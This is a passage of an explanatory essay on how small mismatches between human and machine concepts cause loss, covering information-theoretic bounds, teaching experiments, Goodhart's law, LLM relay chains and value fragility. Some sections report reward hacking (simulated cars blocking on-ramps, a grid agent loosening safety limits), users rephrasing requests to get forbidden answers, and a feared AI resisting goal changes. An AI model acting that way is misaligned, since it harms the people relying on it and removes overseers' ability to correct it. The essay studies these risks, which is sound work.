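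Small errors can also grow when a detailed model's results are translated into simple descriptions. If two detailed models are within α of each other, the descriptions of their results may differ by kα, where k depends on how much the translation stretches distances. For example, if the cut-off for calling something "red" is 0.5, redness values of 0.49 and 0.51 become "not red" (0) and "red" (1). The difference grows from 0.02 to 1, so k is 50.

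In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc uses a similar comparison to translate goals between two models, and shows that a mismatch between the models can leave a particular goal unaffected. An agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. A computer searches for the translations that best preserve the models' predictions. Translating the right-end square into the old model and back recovers it every time, but the chance of recovering the middle square is only 28%, because a corridor of four squares has no middle square. The agent's goal therefore survives the translation, though a goal of standing in the middle would often be lost.

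### When one agent's concept must be a function of another's

All these measures require access to both agents' concepts or models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when an agent can be sure, without knowing another agent's concepts, that its own concept will translate into them.

Suppose Alice and Bob look at photographs of both sides of each apple. The colours of the two sides tend to go together, and Alice explains this by variety. Half the apples are a red variety and half a green one. Her concept of variety meets two conditions:

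- **Mediation:** Once she knows the variety, the colour of one side tells her nothing more about the colour of the other.
- **Redundancy:** Either side, on its own, is enough to identify the variety.

Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about the photographs but may explain them differently, perhaps with a long list of growing conditions. The theorem requires only that his concept meet the mediation condition. It then guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of his, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's concept for an apple can work out its variety.

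This is because Bob's concept must contain everything the two sides have in common, or the sides would still be related once he knew it. The variety shows on both sides, so it is part of what they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's concept would be enough. Bob could use the appearance of the left side as his concept, which trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's concept would then be a function of Bob's only if the left side alone revealed the variety. The same argument applies to the right side.

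In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains after seeing one side, and ε_med the amount by which Bob's concept falls short of mediation, both in bits. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's concept once Bob's is known is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to these errors, but the errors themselves can grow quickly. Suppose Bob's concept meets the mediation condition exactly, but each side of an apple sometimes suggests the wrong variety. An uncertainty of H bits about a yes-or-no matter allows an error rate of at most H/2, which gives these results:

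| How often one side suggests the wrong variety | Largest remaining uncertainty | Apples whose variety Bob's concept is sure to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 100% |
| 1% | 0.16 bits | At least 92% |
| 5% | 0.57 bits | At least 71% |
| 10% | 0.94 bits | At least 53% |

At 10%, the theorem no longer guarantees that Bob's concept will reveal the variety much more often than a coin toss would, though it may.

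Wentworth and Lorell's own example is more favourable. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches give the same result. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

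The two also tested the idea on real data in a blog post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, and each run sorted the flowers into its own groups. According to the theory, the uncertainty about one run's groups, given the other's, should be at most 0.366 bits in one direction and 0.444 in the other. It was actually 0.222 bits both ways, compared with about 1.57 bits without knowing the other run's groups. This is encouraging, but two runs of one program on the same flowers are far more alike than a person and a machine.

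The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same parts and make identical predictions about them. The post leaves open how to handle predictions that agree only approximately, and a person and a machine will rarely agree exactly. A concept that meets both conditions also doesn't always exist. One is easy to find for the temperature of a gas, which can be measured in any small region of the gas, but it is harder to see what would play that role for "justice" or "enthusiastic".

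Even a perfect guarantee would cover less than D1 and D2 do. It would ensure that some function maps Bob's concept to Alice's, but that function could be too complicated for a person to follow. It wouldn't ensure that Bob and Alice use the same name for their concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to find out which words refer to which concepts. The uncertainty, measured in bits, is also an average, so it can be small even if there are rare, total failures.

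### How much longer a message has to be

One effect of a mismatch is that the speaker has to say more. Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan studied this effect in 2011 for differences in expectations. A speaker who says "Annie" to mean the 1982 film relies on the listener to think of that film before any other "Annie". If the listener has different expectations, the speaker has to add the year.

*The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) describes the model and extends its results. Alice wants to send Bob one of several possible messages. She assigns message m probability P(m), and Bob assigns it Q(m). Alice doesn't know Bob's probabilities, but she knows that none of them differs from hers by more than a factor of α. They share a list that assigns each message an endless random string of 0s and 1s. Alice sends the beginning of the string for her message, and Bob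 chooses the message he considers most likely among those whose strings begin that way.

The beginning has to be long enough to exclude every serious rival. Suppose α is 2 and Alice gives her message a probability of 0.4. Bob might give it only 0.2. A rival to which Alice gives 0.1 might also have a probability of 0.2 for Bob, so she has to exclude it. She can ignore any message below 0.1, because Bob is sure to find it less likely than hers. In general, she must exclude every rival whose probability is at least P(m)/α². On average, Bob can then recover her message without error from at most

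H(P) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits,

where H(P), the entropy, is roughly the number of bits she would need if they had the same expectations. Each doubling of α adds two bits. If Alice and Bob differ by a factor of up to 16, the extra cost is 10 bits. Braverman and Juba prove that, for large α, no error-free method can do much better in the worst case.

If Alice and Bob can accept an occasional error, the message can be shorter. With an error probability of ε, the extra length falls to log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits. For a factor of 1,024 and an error rate of 1%, this is 17.6 bits instead of 22. In this model, Alice and Bob can therefore tolerate a larger difference at the same extra length by accepting a proportionally higher error rate.

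The extra bits a one-way message needs can far exceed the average difference between Alice's and Bob's expectations. The usual measure of that average is relative entropy, the mean of log₂(P(m)/Q(m)) over the messages Alice sends. Suppose they have almost the same expectations, except that she sends one particular message once in 1,000 times and he expects it once in a million. Their relative entropy is only about 0.01 bits, but α is about 1,000, so the worst-case term 2 log₂ α is about 20 bits. Braverman and Juba explain that relative entropy is essentially the right measure if Bob can reply and tell Alice when to stop. In a one-way message, Alice has to allow for every set of expectations Bob might have. A printed explanation is also one-way, which is another reason it tolerates less mismatch than a conversation.

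Knowing roughly what the other person expects stops helping once the mismatch is large enough. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) notes that Alice can always ignore expectations and send her message's position in a list of all N possible messages, which takes log₂ N bits. For 1,000 messages, this is about 10 bits. If H(P) is 4 bits, the method with random strings guarantees an average of 4 + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, so it stops being worthwhile when α reaches about 4.

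These results show exactly how a loss grows with a mismatch in what people expect, not in what words mean. Alice and Bob share the list of strings, so they never disagree about what a string stands for. The results apply most directly to ambiguous words, where both people know the possible meanings but differ over which is likely.

### Teaching and correcting across a mismatch

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, directly varied the mismatch between a teacher and a student. Each sees the same objects on a grid, with similar objects close together. The teacher knows which category each object belongs to and reveals one example from each category, and the student has to work out the categories of the remaining objects. The researchers created the mismatch by shuffling some of the objects on the teacher's grid. The teacher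 chooses an example from the centre of a category on its own grid, but on the student's grid that example may lie at the category's edge, where it is a poor guide to the other members.

In simulations, students learned more from teachers whose grids were more like their own, and sometimes more from a teacher who made mistakes than from an accurate one with a very different grid. Machine teachers then taught 480 people, some of whom saw a grid of 36 blank cells and others 49 drawings of dinosaurs. Students were about as accurate with a teacher who made no errors and had an alignment score of 0.3 as with one who had an error rate of 40% and a score of 0.8.

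In that comparison, the researchers chose the teachers' examples as if the teachers were always right and simulated the errors afterwards, so it doesn't show how people react to a teacher who is often wrong. The correlation between alignment and accuracy also varied. When the categories were columns of the grid, it was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank cells. Each correlation was calculated from six levels of alignment, and the lower one could easily be due to chance. Among well-aligned teachers, it was less clear that more alignment helped. Small mismatches may have been harmless, but people also ignored the rule that the teachers expected them to use, and several filled in the grid with tiled patterns instead.

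A teacher who knows a student's grid can choose examples to suit it. In further simulations, this worked well for one student, but when the teacher had to choose the same examples for a whole class, average accuracy fell rapidly as the class grew. An explanation printed for thousands of readers has a similar problem, since changing a word to suit one reader may make the explanation worse for another.

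The researchers also tested whether measured alignment could predict which teacher would suit which student. In one simulated school, assigning students at random gave an average accuracy of 33%, and giving everyone the most accurate teacher gave 37%. Taking alignment into account raised average accuracy only to 38%, although the best possible assignment would have reached 43%. Alignment affected learning in these experiments, but the measure was too imprecise to be much use for choosing a teacher.

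A mismatch can also affect communication when a person corrects a concept-based model. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies people who aren't sure of their corrections. Such models usually learn from labels that mark a concept as definitely present (1) or absent (0). A doctor who is fairly confident that an x-ray shows a lung lesion might want to enter 0.7, but the model hasn't been trained to interpret intermediate values. In the earlier apple sorter, where "red" has a weight of 3, entering 0.7 instead of 1 lowers the score by 0.9, whether or not that is the right response to a person's doubt.

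Collins and colleagues simulated this with chest x-rays and with pictures of handwritten digits that a model had to add up. They varied the uncertainty of the corrections from none to complete. Even low uncertainty made corrections significantly less useful, and the loss became sharper as uncertainty grew. Models trained on somewhat uncertain labels performed better with uncertain corrections, even if the uncertainty in training differed from that in the corrections, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an unsure person provides less information. The improvement from training suggests that the rest occurred because the models hadn't learned to use uncertain corrections.

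People often express uncertainty in words, which creates another mismatch. In a well-known set of bird pictures, annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These words have to be converted into probabilities before a model can use them, and Collins and colleagues point out that the choice of probabilities affects the model's performance. A single mark can also be ambiguous. An annotator who is "guessing" that a wing is brown may be unsure whether it is brown or grey, or may not be able to see the wing.

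How the loss grows with the mismatch depends on the case. When a speaker moves the boundary between two words, doubling the shift quadruples the extra loss. When expectations differ, each doubling of the factor adds two bits. When an uncertain person corrects a model, even a little uncertainty causes a substantial loss. Premise 4 therefore holds for a particular task, kind of mismatch and set of cases, but no general formula converts a mismatch into a loss. A maker who finds that a 6% mismatch does no harm in sorting apples has learned very little about the effect of the same mismatch in reading x-rays.

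### Agreement between people as a yardstick

We can judge whether a measured mismatch is large by comparing it with how much people disagree with each other. If two people disagree about 6% of apples, it seems unreasonable to reject a machine for disagreeing with one of them just as often.

The comparison should begin with how consistently one person uses the word. Participants in Marti and colleagues' study repeated their answers 88% of the time, which is what random slips in about 6% of answers would produce. A machine whose concept matched such a person's exactly would still disagree with about 6% of her answers. If she labelled the 1,000 apples with the same consistency, the 60 disputed apples would not be evidence of a mismatch. Checking her consistency requires asking her to label the apples again.

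Agreement between people then shows how much variation listeners already tolerate. But two pairs can disagree equally often for very different reasons. Suppose Anna, Ben and the machine label the 1,000 apples as most people would, except that Anna differs on 30 pink-cheeked apples, Ben on 30 other pink-cheeked apples, and the machine on 30 green apples with red stickers. Any two of them disagree about 60 apples. These counts don't distinguish the machine from a third person, although no person would call a green apple red because of its sticker.

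The total number of disagreements is less informative than the share that falls on cases where people are unanimous. If ten more people labeled the disputed apples, they would probably be divided over the pink-cheeked ones, as Anna and Ben are, but all ten would call the stickered apples green. The share is therefore 100% for the machine and close to 0 for Anna and Ben.

Agreement among people can also be too low a standard for a machine. A machine that interpreted the survey question about smoking 100 cigarettes as variably as people did would meet that standard and still produce poor statistics. In other cases, a machine can beat the standard by always giving the most popular answer, because it will then agree with people more often than they agree with one another, regardless of how it handles unusual cases.

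Looking at where the disagreements fall can reveal a strange error only if the sample includes cases that trigger it. If none of the 1,000 apples has a sticker, the machine will pass every comparison with Anna and Ben, and the error won't show until stickered apples arrive after the test.

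## When a small mismatch does large harm

Stickered apples might arrive after the test by chance, or because somebody profits from sending them. In the second case, we can't use the rate of disagreement in the test batch to estimate the rate in the crate.

### Choosing the disputed apples

In the opening example, the machine called 420 of 1,000 apples red, and the person disagreed about 40 of those. Suppose a shop pays for every apple the machine labels "red", and the 40 disputed apples are unripe and cost the supplier less. If the shop orders 40 apples, the supplier will send exactly those, so the whole delivery will consist of disputed apples even though they make up only 4% of the batch.

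If a supplier picked "red" apples at random, about 10% of them would be wrong. That share would rise with the strength of the supplier's preference for the disputed apples.

| Chance of picking a disputed apple, compared with any other "red" one | Wrong apples in a small order |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10% |
| 10 times as high | 51% |
| 100 times as high | 91% |

A larger order limits the damage because the supplier runs out of disputed apples. An order for all 420 "red" apples contains the same 40 wrong ones whatever the supplier wants. But this limit disappears if growers can produce more disputed apples, for example by planting the pink-cheeked variety or printing red stickers.

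This kind of harm requires someone who gains from the mismatch and can find the cases where it occurs. No such person is involved when a grocer reads the labels on her own apples. Selection on this scale is also easy to detect, because if the supplier picked at random, the chance that five apples from the crate would all be wrong is less than 1 in 100,000.

### When a measure becomes a target

Selection of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this law for machines that have an incomplete description of what people want.

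In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine keeps improving its score on the attributes in its goal.

Their example is a site that recommends videos. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, the site starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and the machine's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

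| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Machine's score | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine improves the site at first, because the site starts with plenty of diversity and little revenue. Then it goes too far and leaves the site worse than it was at the start, even though the machine's own score rises throughout.

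According to the theorem, the value can fall below any level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given value must be compact.) Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. Second, some attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. In the example, that attribute can't fall below 0, so the designer ends up only 1.9 points worse off than at the start.

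Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine measures the attributes in its goal perfectly, so all the harm comes from the attributes the goal omits. Their theorem is therefore a stronger objection to partial alignment than to small differences in meaning. Unlike a word that nobody uses, an attribute omitted from the goal still matters, because the machine can sacrifice it.

The theorem applies once somebody uses the machine's concepts as a target. Marconato and colleagues, however, were writing about explanations, and an apple sorter that only prints labels isn't used to increase anything.

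Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the harm. One way is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but this is difficult if nobody has a full list of them. Another is for a person to revise the goal regularly, so that it always contains the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. After that, no shift of resources helps, and the person should stop the machine. Revising the goal works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough between revisions, and doesn't prevent the person from revising its goal.

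### When the harm stays bounded

A measure can also cover the right thing but contain errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold.

If the goal G and the error ξ follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the goal keeps improving as selection on the measure gets stricter. When the two are independent and the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point on the measure corresponds to a gain of about 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, points in the goal. The correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero among the selected cases, but selection still improves the goal, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

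The opposite can happen if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. In the paper's example, the largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Almost every very high score is then due to error, and the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the score threshold rises. A camera that reads every apple as slightly too red or not red enough is like the benign case, while a sticker that gives a green apple the highest possible redness reading is like the harmful one.

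*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) limits the harm by restricting how far a machine can depart from ordinary behaviour. The researchers simulated a road on which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The real goal was to shorten commutes, but the cars were rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which is normally higher when commutes are shorter. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Measured by commuting time, the result was about 25 times as bad as before training. When the researchers also penalised the cars for getting into situations that were rare in ordinary driving, the result was about half as bad as before training.

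They prove that the improvement in the real goal is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in the measure − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both improvements in standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between the measure and the goal in ordinary behaviour, and χ² is a statistic for how far the new behaviour departs from it. For the 1,000 apples, the correlation between the machine's "red" and the person's is about 0.88. If ordinary behaviour means taking apples at random from the whole batch, the formula gives the following guarantees.

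| Where the supplier takes apples from | χ² | Guaranteed share that are red to the person | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| The 420 that the machine calls red | 1.4 | 74% | 90% |
| The 40 disputed ones | 24 | None | 0% |

The same concept is useful to a supplier who takes all the "red" apples but worthless to one who seeks out the 40 disputed ones. The guarantee also depends on knowing the correlation and staying within the cases ordinary behaviour includes, so it doesn't cover stickered apples if the original batch had none.

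### Disputes at the boundary

Some institutions deal mostly with disputed cases, even without a dishonest supplier. The American Tariff Act of 1883 imposed a 10% duty on imported vegetables but none on fruit. In 1887 the Nix family sued the customs collector at the port of New York to recover the duty they had paid on tomatoes from the West Indies.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Hedden*, the lawyers argued over the words "fruit" and "vegetable", and both sides read out dictionary definitions. The importers also called two witnesses who had sold fruit and vegetables for thirty years. One of them said that the trade used "fruit" only for plants, or parts of plants, that contain the seeds. Tomatoes fit that description, but so do cucumbers and squashes, whose definitions the collector's lawyer read out.

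In 1893 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* quotes the Court's reasoning that people eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, and not as dessert like most fruit.

A botanist and a cook agree that an apple is a fruit and a potato is a vegetable, so people don't go to court over those cases. Even if importers and customs officers agree about 99% of shipments, a judge may see only the 1% they dispute. In those cases, even a slight difference between two ideas of a vegetable can determine whether an importer pays a 10% duty or none.

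The harm in this case was still small, because the importers stood to lose only the duty and the ruling settled what everyone would pay in future. A borderline case matters far more when eligibility for a medical treatment or a disability payment depends on it, especially if the applicant can't wait six years for an answer.

Written rules for AI systems raise similar problems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, mention training systems using a "constitution", a document meant to make them helpful, harmless and honest. A person and a model might agree on whether nearly every answer is harmless but disagree about the safe dose of a medicine. Jones and colleagues found that "enthusiastic" made a model's writing more dishonest, which shows that a plain word can have effects that surprise the person who chose it.

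Like the supplier, people who want a forbidden answer have a reason to look for disputed cases. They can rephrase a request until the model reads it as harmless, and no judge reviews the case before the model replies. The same misreading can also recur in millions of conversations. But the company that wrote the rule can correct a misreading much faster than a court can, by adding an example and retraining or re-instructing every copy of the model.

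### Messages passed along a chain

Small errors can also add up when a message is relayed many times. If each relay preserves the meaning with probability 0.94, independently of the others, all ten relays preserve it with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The final message is correct more often than that if later errors can undo earlier ones, as when a second error turns a yes-or-no message back into the original. If every relay makes the same mistake, such as calling the same pinkish apples red, only the first one does damage.

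| Relays | A lost meaning never returns | Errors can cancel | All relays make the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 73% | 76% | 94% |
| 10 | 54% | 64% | 94% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 94% |

Experiments with language models have found that errors sometimes grow and sometimes stay stable. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine in the translated version. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. For the same model and set of news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

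A capable model that only has to pass on facts loses very little. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models briefs containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task, and had them rewrite each brief six times, each time seeing only the previous version. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, from free prose to structured data. If each rewrite had independently lost 6% of the facts, only 69% would have survived. Most of the loss came in the first rewrite, and the message hardly changed after that. A much smaller model preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts.

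Chains of models can do far worse when they have to transform the content instead of copying it. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

Zeng also put a wrong name into the small model's messages halfway through. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, without detectably damaging the other facts. No relay could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message identified the right person.

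Errors are less likely to cancel out if they mostly go in one direction. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. In one case, a radiology report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for something on an x-ray, and a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as to make it less certain.

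When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences and none had changed back, the figure after five rounds would have been 67%. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round, and later rounds added little. Another language model judged the certainty. It agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical person did, but people often disagreed about which text was more certain. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but about 40% of their rewrites of scientific findings still changed the certainty.

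Repeated rewriting can also pull different texts towards the same point. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), chains of 50 models rewrote texts, and the researchers predicted the final length, difficulty or tone from the initial value. Suppose the rule for difficulty is

final = 6 + 0.4 × initial.

A text that starts at 20 reaches 14 after one chain and 11.6 after a second. One that starts at 5 rises to 8 and then to 9.2. Both are approaching 10, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The attraction was weaker when the models had to rephrase a text than when they could continue it freely. Errors that level off in this way can still do harm, because two texts that began with different messages may end up nearly the same.

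### Misread concepts and misread wishes

People often want machines to work out their goals by watching what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a machine that misreads a person's concepts will also misread what the person wants. Suppose someone waiting to cross a road stands in a bike lane without noticing it. A machine that assumes they know they are in a bike lane could conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

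The researchers worked this out for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the goals that best explain a person's behaviour. In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through another building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. The usual method assumes that she knows the building is unlocked and infers that she prefers fast food.

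Suppose the machine observes her in three places. In the first, the bakery is on the street and she goes to it. In the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Suppose also that when she believes she can reach both, she picks the one she likes less 10% of the time. If she knows the doors are unlocked, the probability of her three choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. On that assumption, a machine that starts by treating both preferences as equally likely will end up assigning a 90% probability to her preferring the restaurant.

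If she doesn't know about the doors, the restaurant is her only option in the last two places. Her choices then have a probability of 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers the restaurant. A machine that assigns equal probability to her knowing and not knowing about the doors will correctly infer that she prefers the bakery, with about 83% confidence.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated mazes. When the person overlooked the shortcuts to a preferred goal, the usual method gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while a method that inferred both beliefs and preferences gave the right one. They also showed the routes to 100 people, and 70% correctly identified the person's preference in the difficult case, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. However, the researchers had told these participants that people might overlook the shortcuts. They had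 also specified in their method exactly which feature of the maze a person might misunderstand, but a real street has far too many features to list this way.

They also give an upper limit on how much a machine can lose by ignoring the person's simplified picture of the world. As a share of the largest possible total reward, it is

γ/(1 − γ) × mismatch.

The mismatch is the largest difference, in any situation, between what the person expects an action to do and what it does. γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With a mismatch of 0.01, the limit is 9% if γ is 0.9 and 99% if it is 0.99. A small mismatch could therefore greatly harm someone with long-term plans, although this is a limit and not a forecast. Alice's mismatch is large on this measure because she is completely wrong about a door, even if she is right about the rest of the city.

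The remedy in these experiments was to have the machine allow for a mismatch without first removing it. Bob benefited in the same way when he expected Ann's "blue" to differ from his own.

### Whether value is fragile

Some people think that a slightly wrong idea of human values would be catastrophic in a powerful AI. In the 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagined a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Most people would consider that future nearly worthless.

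Katja Grace, who also studies risks from AI, questioned this argument in a 2022 essay. She argued that human faces are complicated too, and anyone who tried to list everything that makes a face look right would probably leave something out. Yet image generators learn from examples and produce convincing faces with nothing obvious missing. Machines might learn human values equally well. Grace also pointed out that people differ in their values, and we don't usually regard that as a catastrophe.

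A concept can be good enough for producing ordinary examples and still be a bad target for optimisation. An image generator produces typical faces, but a program that searches for the picture that a face detector scores highest may find a pattern that no person would recognise as a face.

A small mismatch also causes more disagreement when things vary in more ways. Suppose a concept covers everything within a certain distance of a typical example, and two agents' distances differ by 1%. If things are evenly spread and vary in two ways, the agents disagree about 2% of what the broader concept covers. If things vary in 100 ways, they disagree about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real things tend to cluster around typical examples, which favours Grace's view, but a system searching for extremes still has a large disputed region to search.

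Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes is likely to cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, an agent manages the software of a power grid and gets a reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. The designers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't list every other one in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe goal for such an agent might require millions or billions of terabytes of information about what people want.

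The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Grace's example of faces depends on the opposite assumption, because learning from examples works only if one case tells you something about similar cases. Marklund and colleagues also extend the theorem to an agent that can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that it would still need an enormous amount of information. Neither version settles the dispute, because much of it is about how far a machine can generalise from what it has learned about human values.

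They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a goal with very little information about what people want can be better than no information at all, if the agent optimises it gently enough and stays close to harmless behaviour. The theorem establishes that a suitable limit on the agent exists, but doesn't specify what it is.

Yudkowsky and Grace could therefore agree on how closely a machine's values match ours and still disagree about the danger. Yudkowsky expects a powerful system to push its goals to extremes, while Grace doubts that AI systems will necessarily do this.

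They also differ on whether people could correct such a system. Those who fear the worst expect a capable system to resist a change to its goal, because the change would stop it from achieving its current goal. Such resistance would violate a condition for the repeated revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The harm from a slightly wrong concept of human values is limited to what occurs before people notice and fix the problem, but only if they can still intervene.

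## Setting the tolerable mismatch for an application

Marconato and colleagues leave each application to set its own limit on mismatch, but they give no procedure for setting it. John McCarthy, in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, had raised much the same problem for robots. A planning program might use a simple theory in which one block is either on another or not, but the robot has to carry out the plan with real blocks, which can sit off-centre or hang over an edge. The plan will work only if the robot's "on" is close enough to the theory's "on", and McCarthy asked, "How well must they correspond?"

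For simple plans, he suggested checking the result against the simple theory's prediction. After the robot makes its move, someone describes the outcome in the theory's terms. If the description matches the prediction, the two meanings were close enough for that move. Beckers and colleagues later turned this comparison into a measure of error, and his version requires that error to be zero.

The same mismatch can be harmless in one plan and ruin another. Suppose the blocks are 10 cm wide, and the robot counts a block as "on" the one below even if it is 2 cm off-centre. If each block is placed 2 cm further towards the same side, a tower of four will stand but a tower of six will fall. In the tower of six, the centre of gravity of the top five blocks is 6 cm from the middle of the bottom block, and that block's edge is only 5 cm from its middle.

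### From disagreements to a limit

A limit for most words can come from five steps:

1. List the decisions that depend on the word.
2. List the ways the person and the machine can disagree, and what each disagreement leads to.
3. Estimate how often each kind will occur in the cases expected.
4. Put a cost on each kind.
5. Multiply each frequency by its cost, add up the results and compare the total with what the application can bear.

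For the apple sorter, the decision is which crate an apple goes into. In the opening example, only the person considered 2% of the apples red, and only the machine classified another 4% as red. Suppose each apple that only the person considers red sells for 10 cents less because it goes into the cheaper crate, and each apple that only the machine classifies as red costs 50 cents because a customer who paid for a red apple wants a refund. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 10 + 0.04 × 50 = 2.2 cents per apple.

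Now suppose a hospital uses a machine to decide which patients can wait, based on whether it would call them "stable". In 2% of cases, only the nurse would call the patient stable, and the hospital spends $10 on an examination that could have waited. In another 4%, only the machine would call the patient stable, and a patient who needs help quickly doesn't get it, at an average cost of $10,000.

| | Only the person applies the word (2%) | Only the machine applies it (4%) | Expected loss |
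|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, "red" | 10 cents | 50 cents | 2.2 cents an apple |
| Triage, "stable" | $10 | $10,000 | $400.20 a case |

The tolerable mismatch depends on how much money the machine saves. A loss of 2.2 cents an apple is acceptable if the sorter saves 3 cents an apple compared with sorting by hand, but a loss of about $400 is too much if the triage machine saves $20 of a nurse's time. As long as the two kinds of disagreement stay in the same proportion, the tolerance is 6% × 3/2.2, or about 8.2%, for "red" and 6% × 20/400.2, or about 0.3%, for "stable".

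The proportion won't always stay the same, so a single percentage is a poor way to state the limit. The packer could tolerate a mismatch of 30% if every disagreement were of the 10-cent kind, but only 6% if every one were of the 50-cent kind. It is safer to limit the loss itself, or to set a separate limit for each kind of disagreement.

The loss also changes with the mix of cases. If all the disputed apples belong to the pink-cheeked variety, which made up 10% of the batch, the loss will triple to 6.6 cents an apple in a harvest where that variety makes up 30%. The sorter is worth using only while pink-cheeked apples make up less than about 14% of the harvest. This limit is more useful to a packer than any mismatch figure, because he can see which variety he is buying.

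### What the average leaves out

An acceptable average loss can include a rare disaster. Suppose the machine also prints "washed", and once in 200 million apples a mismatch over this word leads to a recall that costs $1 million. This adds half a cent an apple, which brings the expected loss to 2.7 cents, still under the 3-cent limit. But a single recall could bankrupt a small packer. He also needs a limit on any single loss, set at the most he could survive, and a separate safeguard such as insurance for anything that could exceed it.

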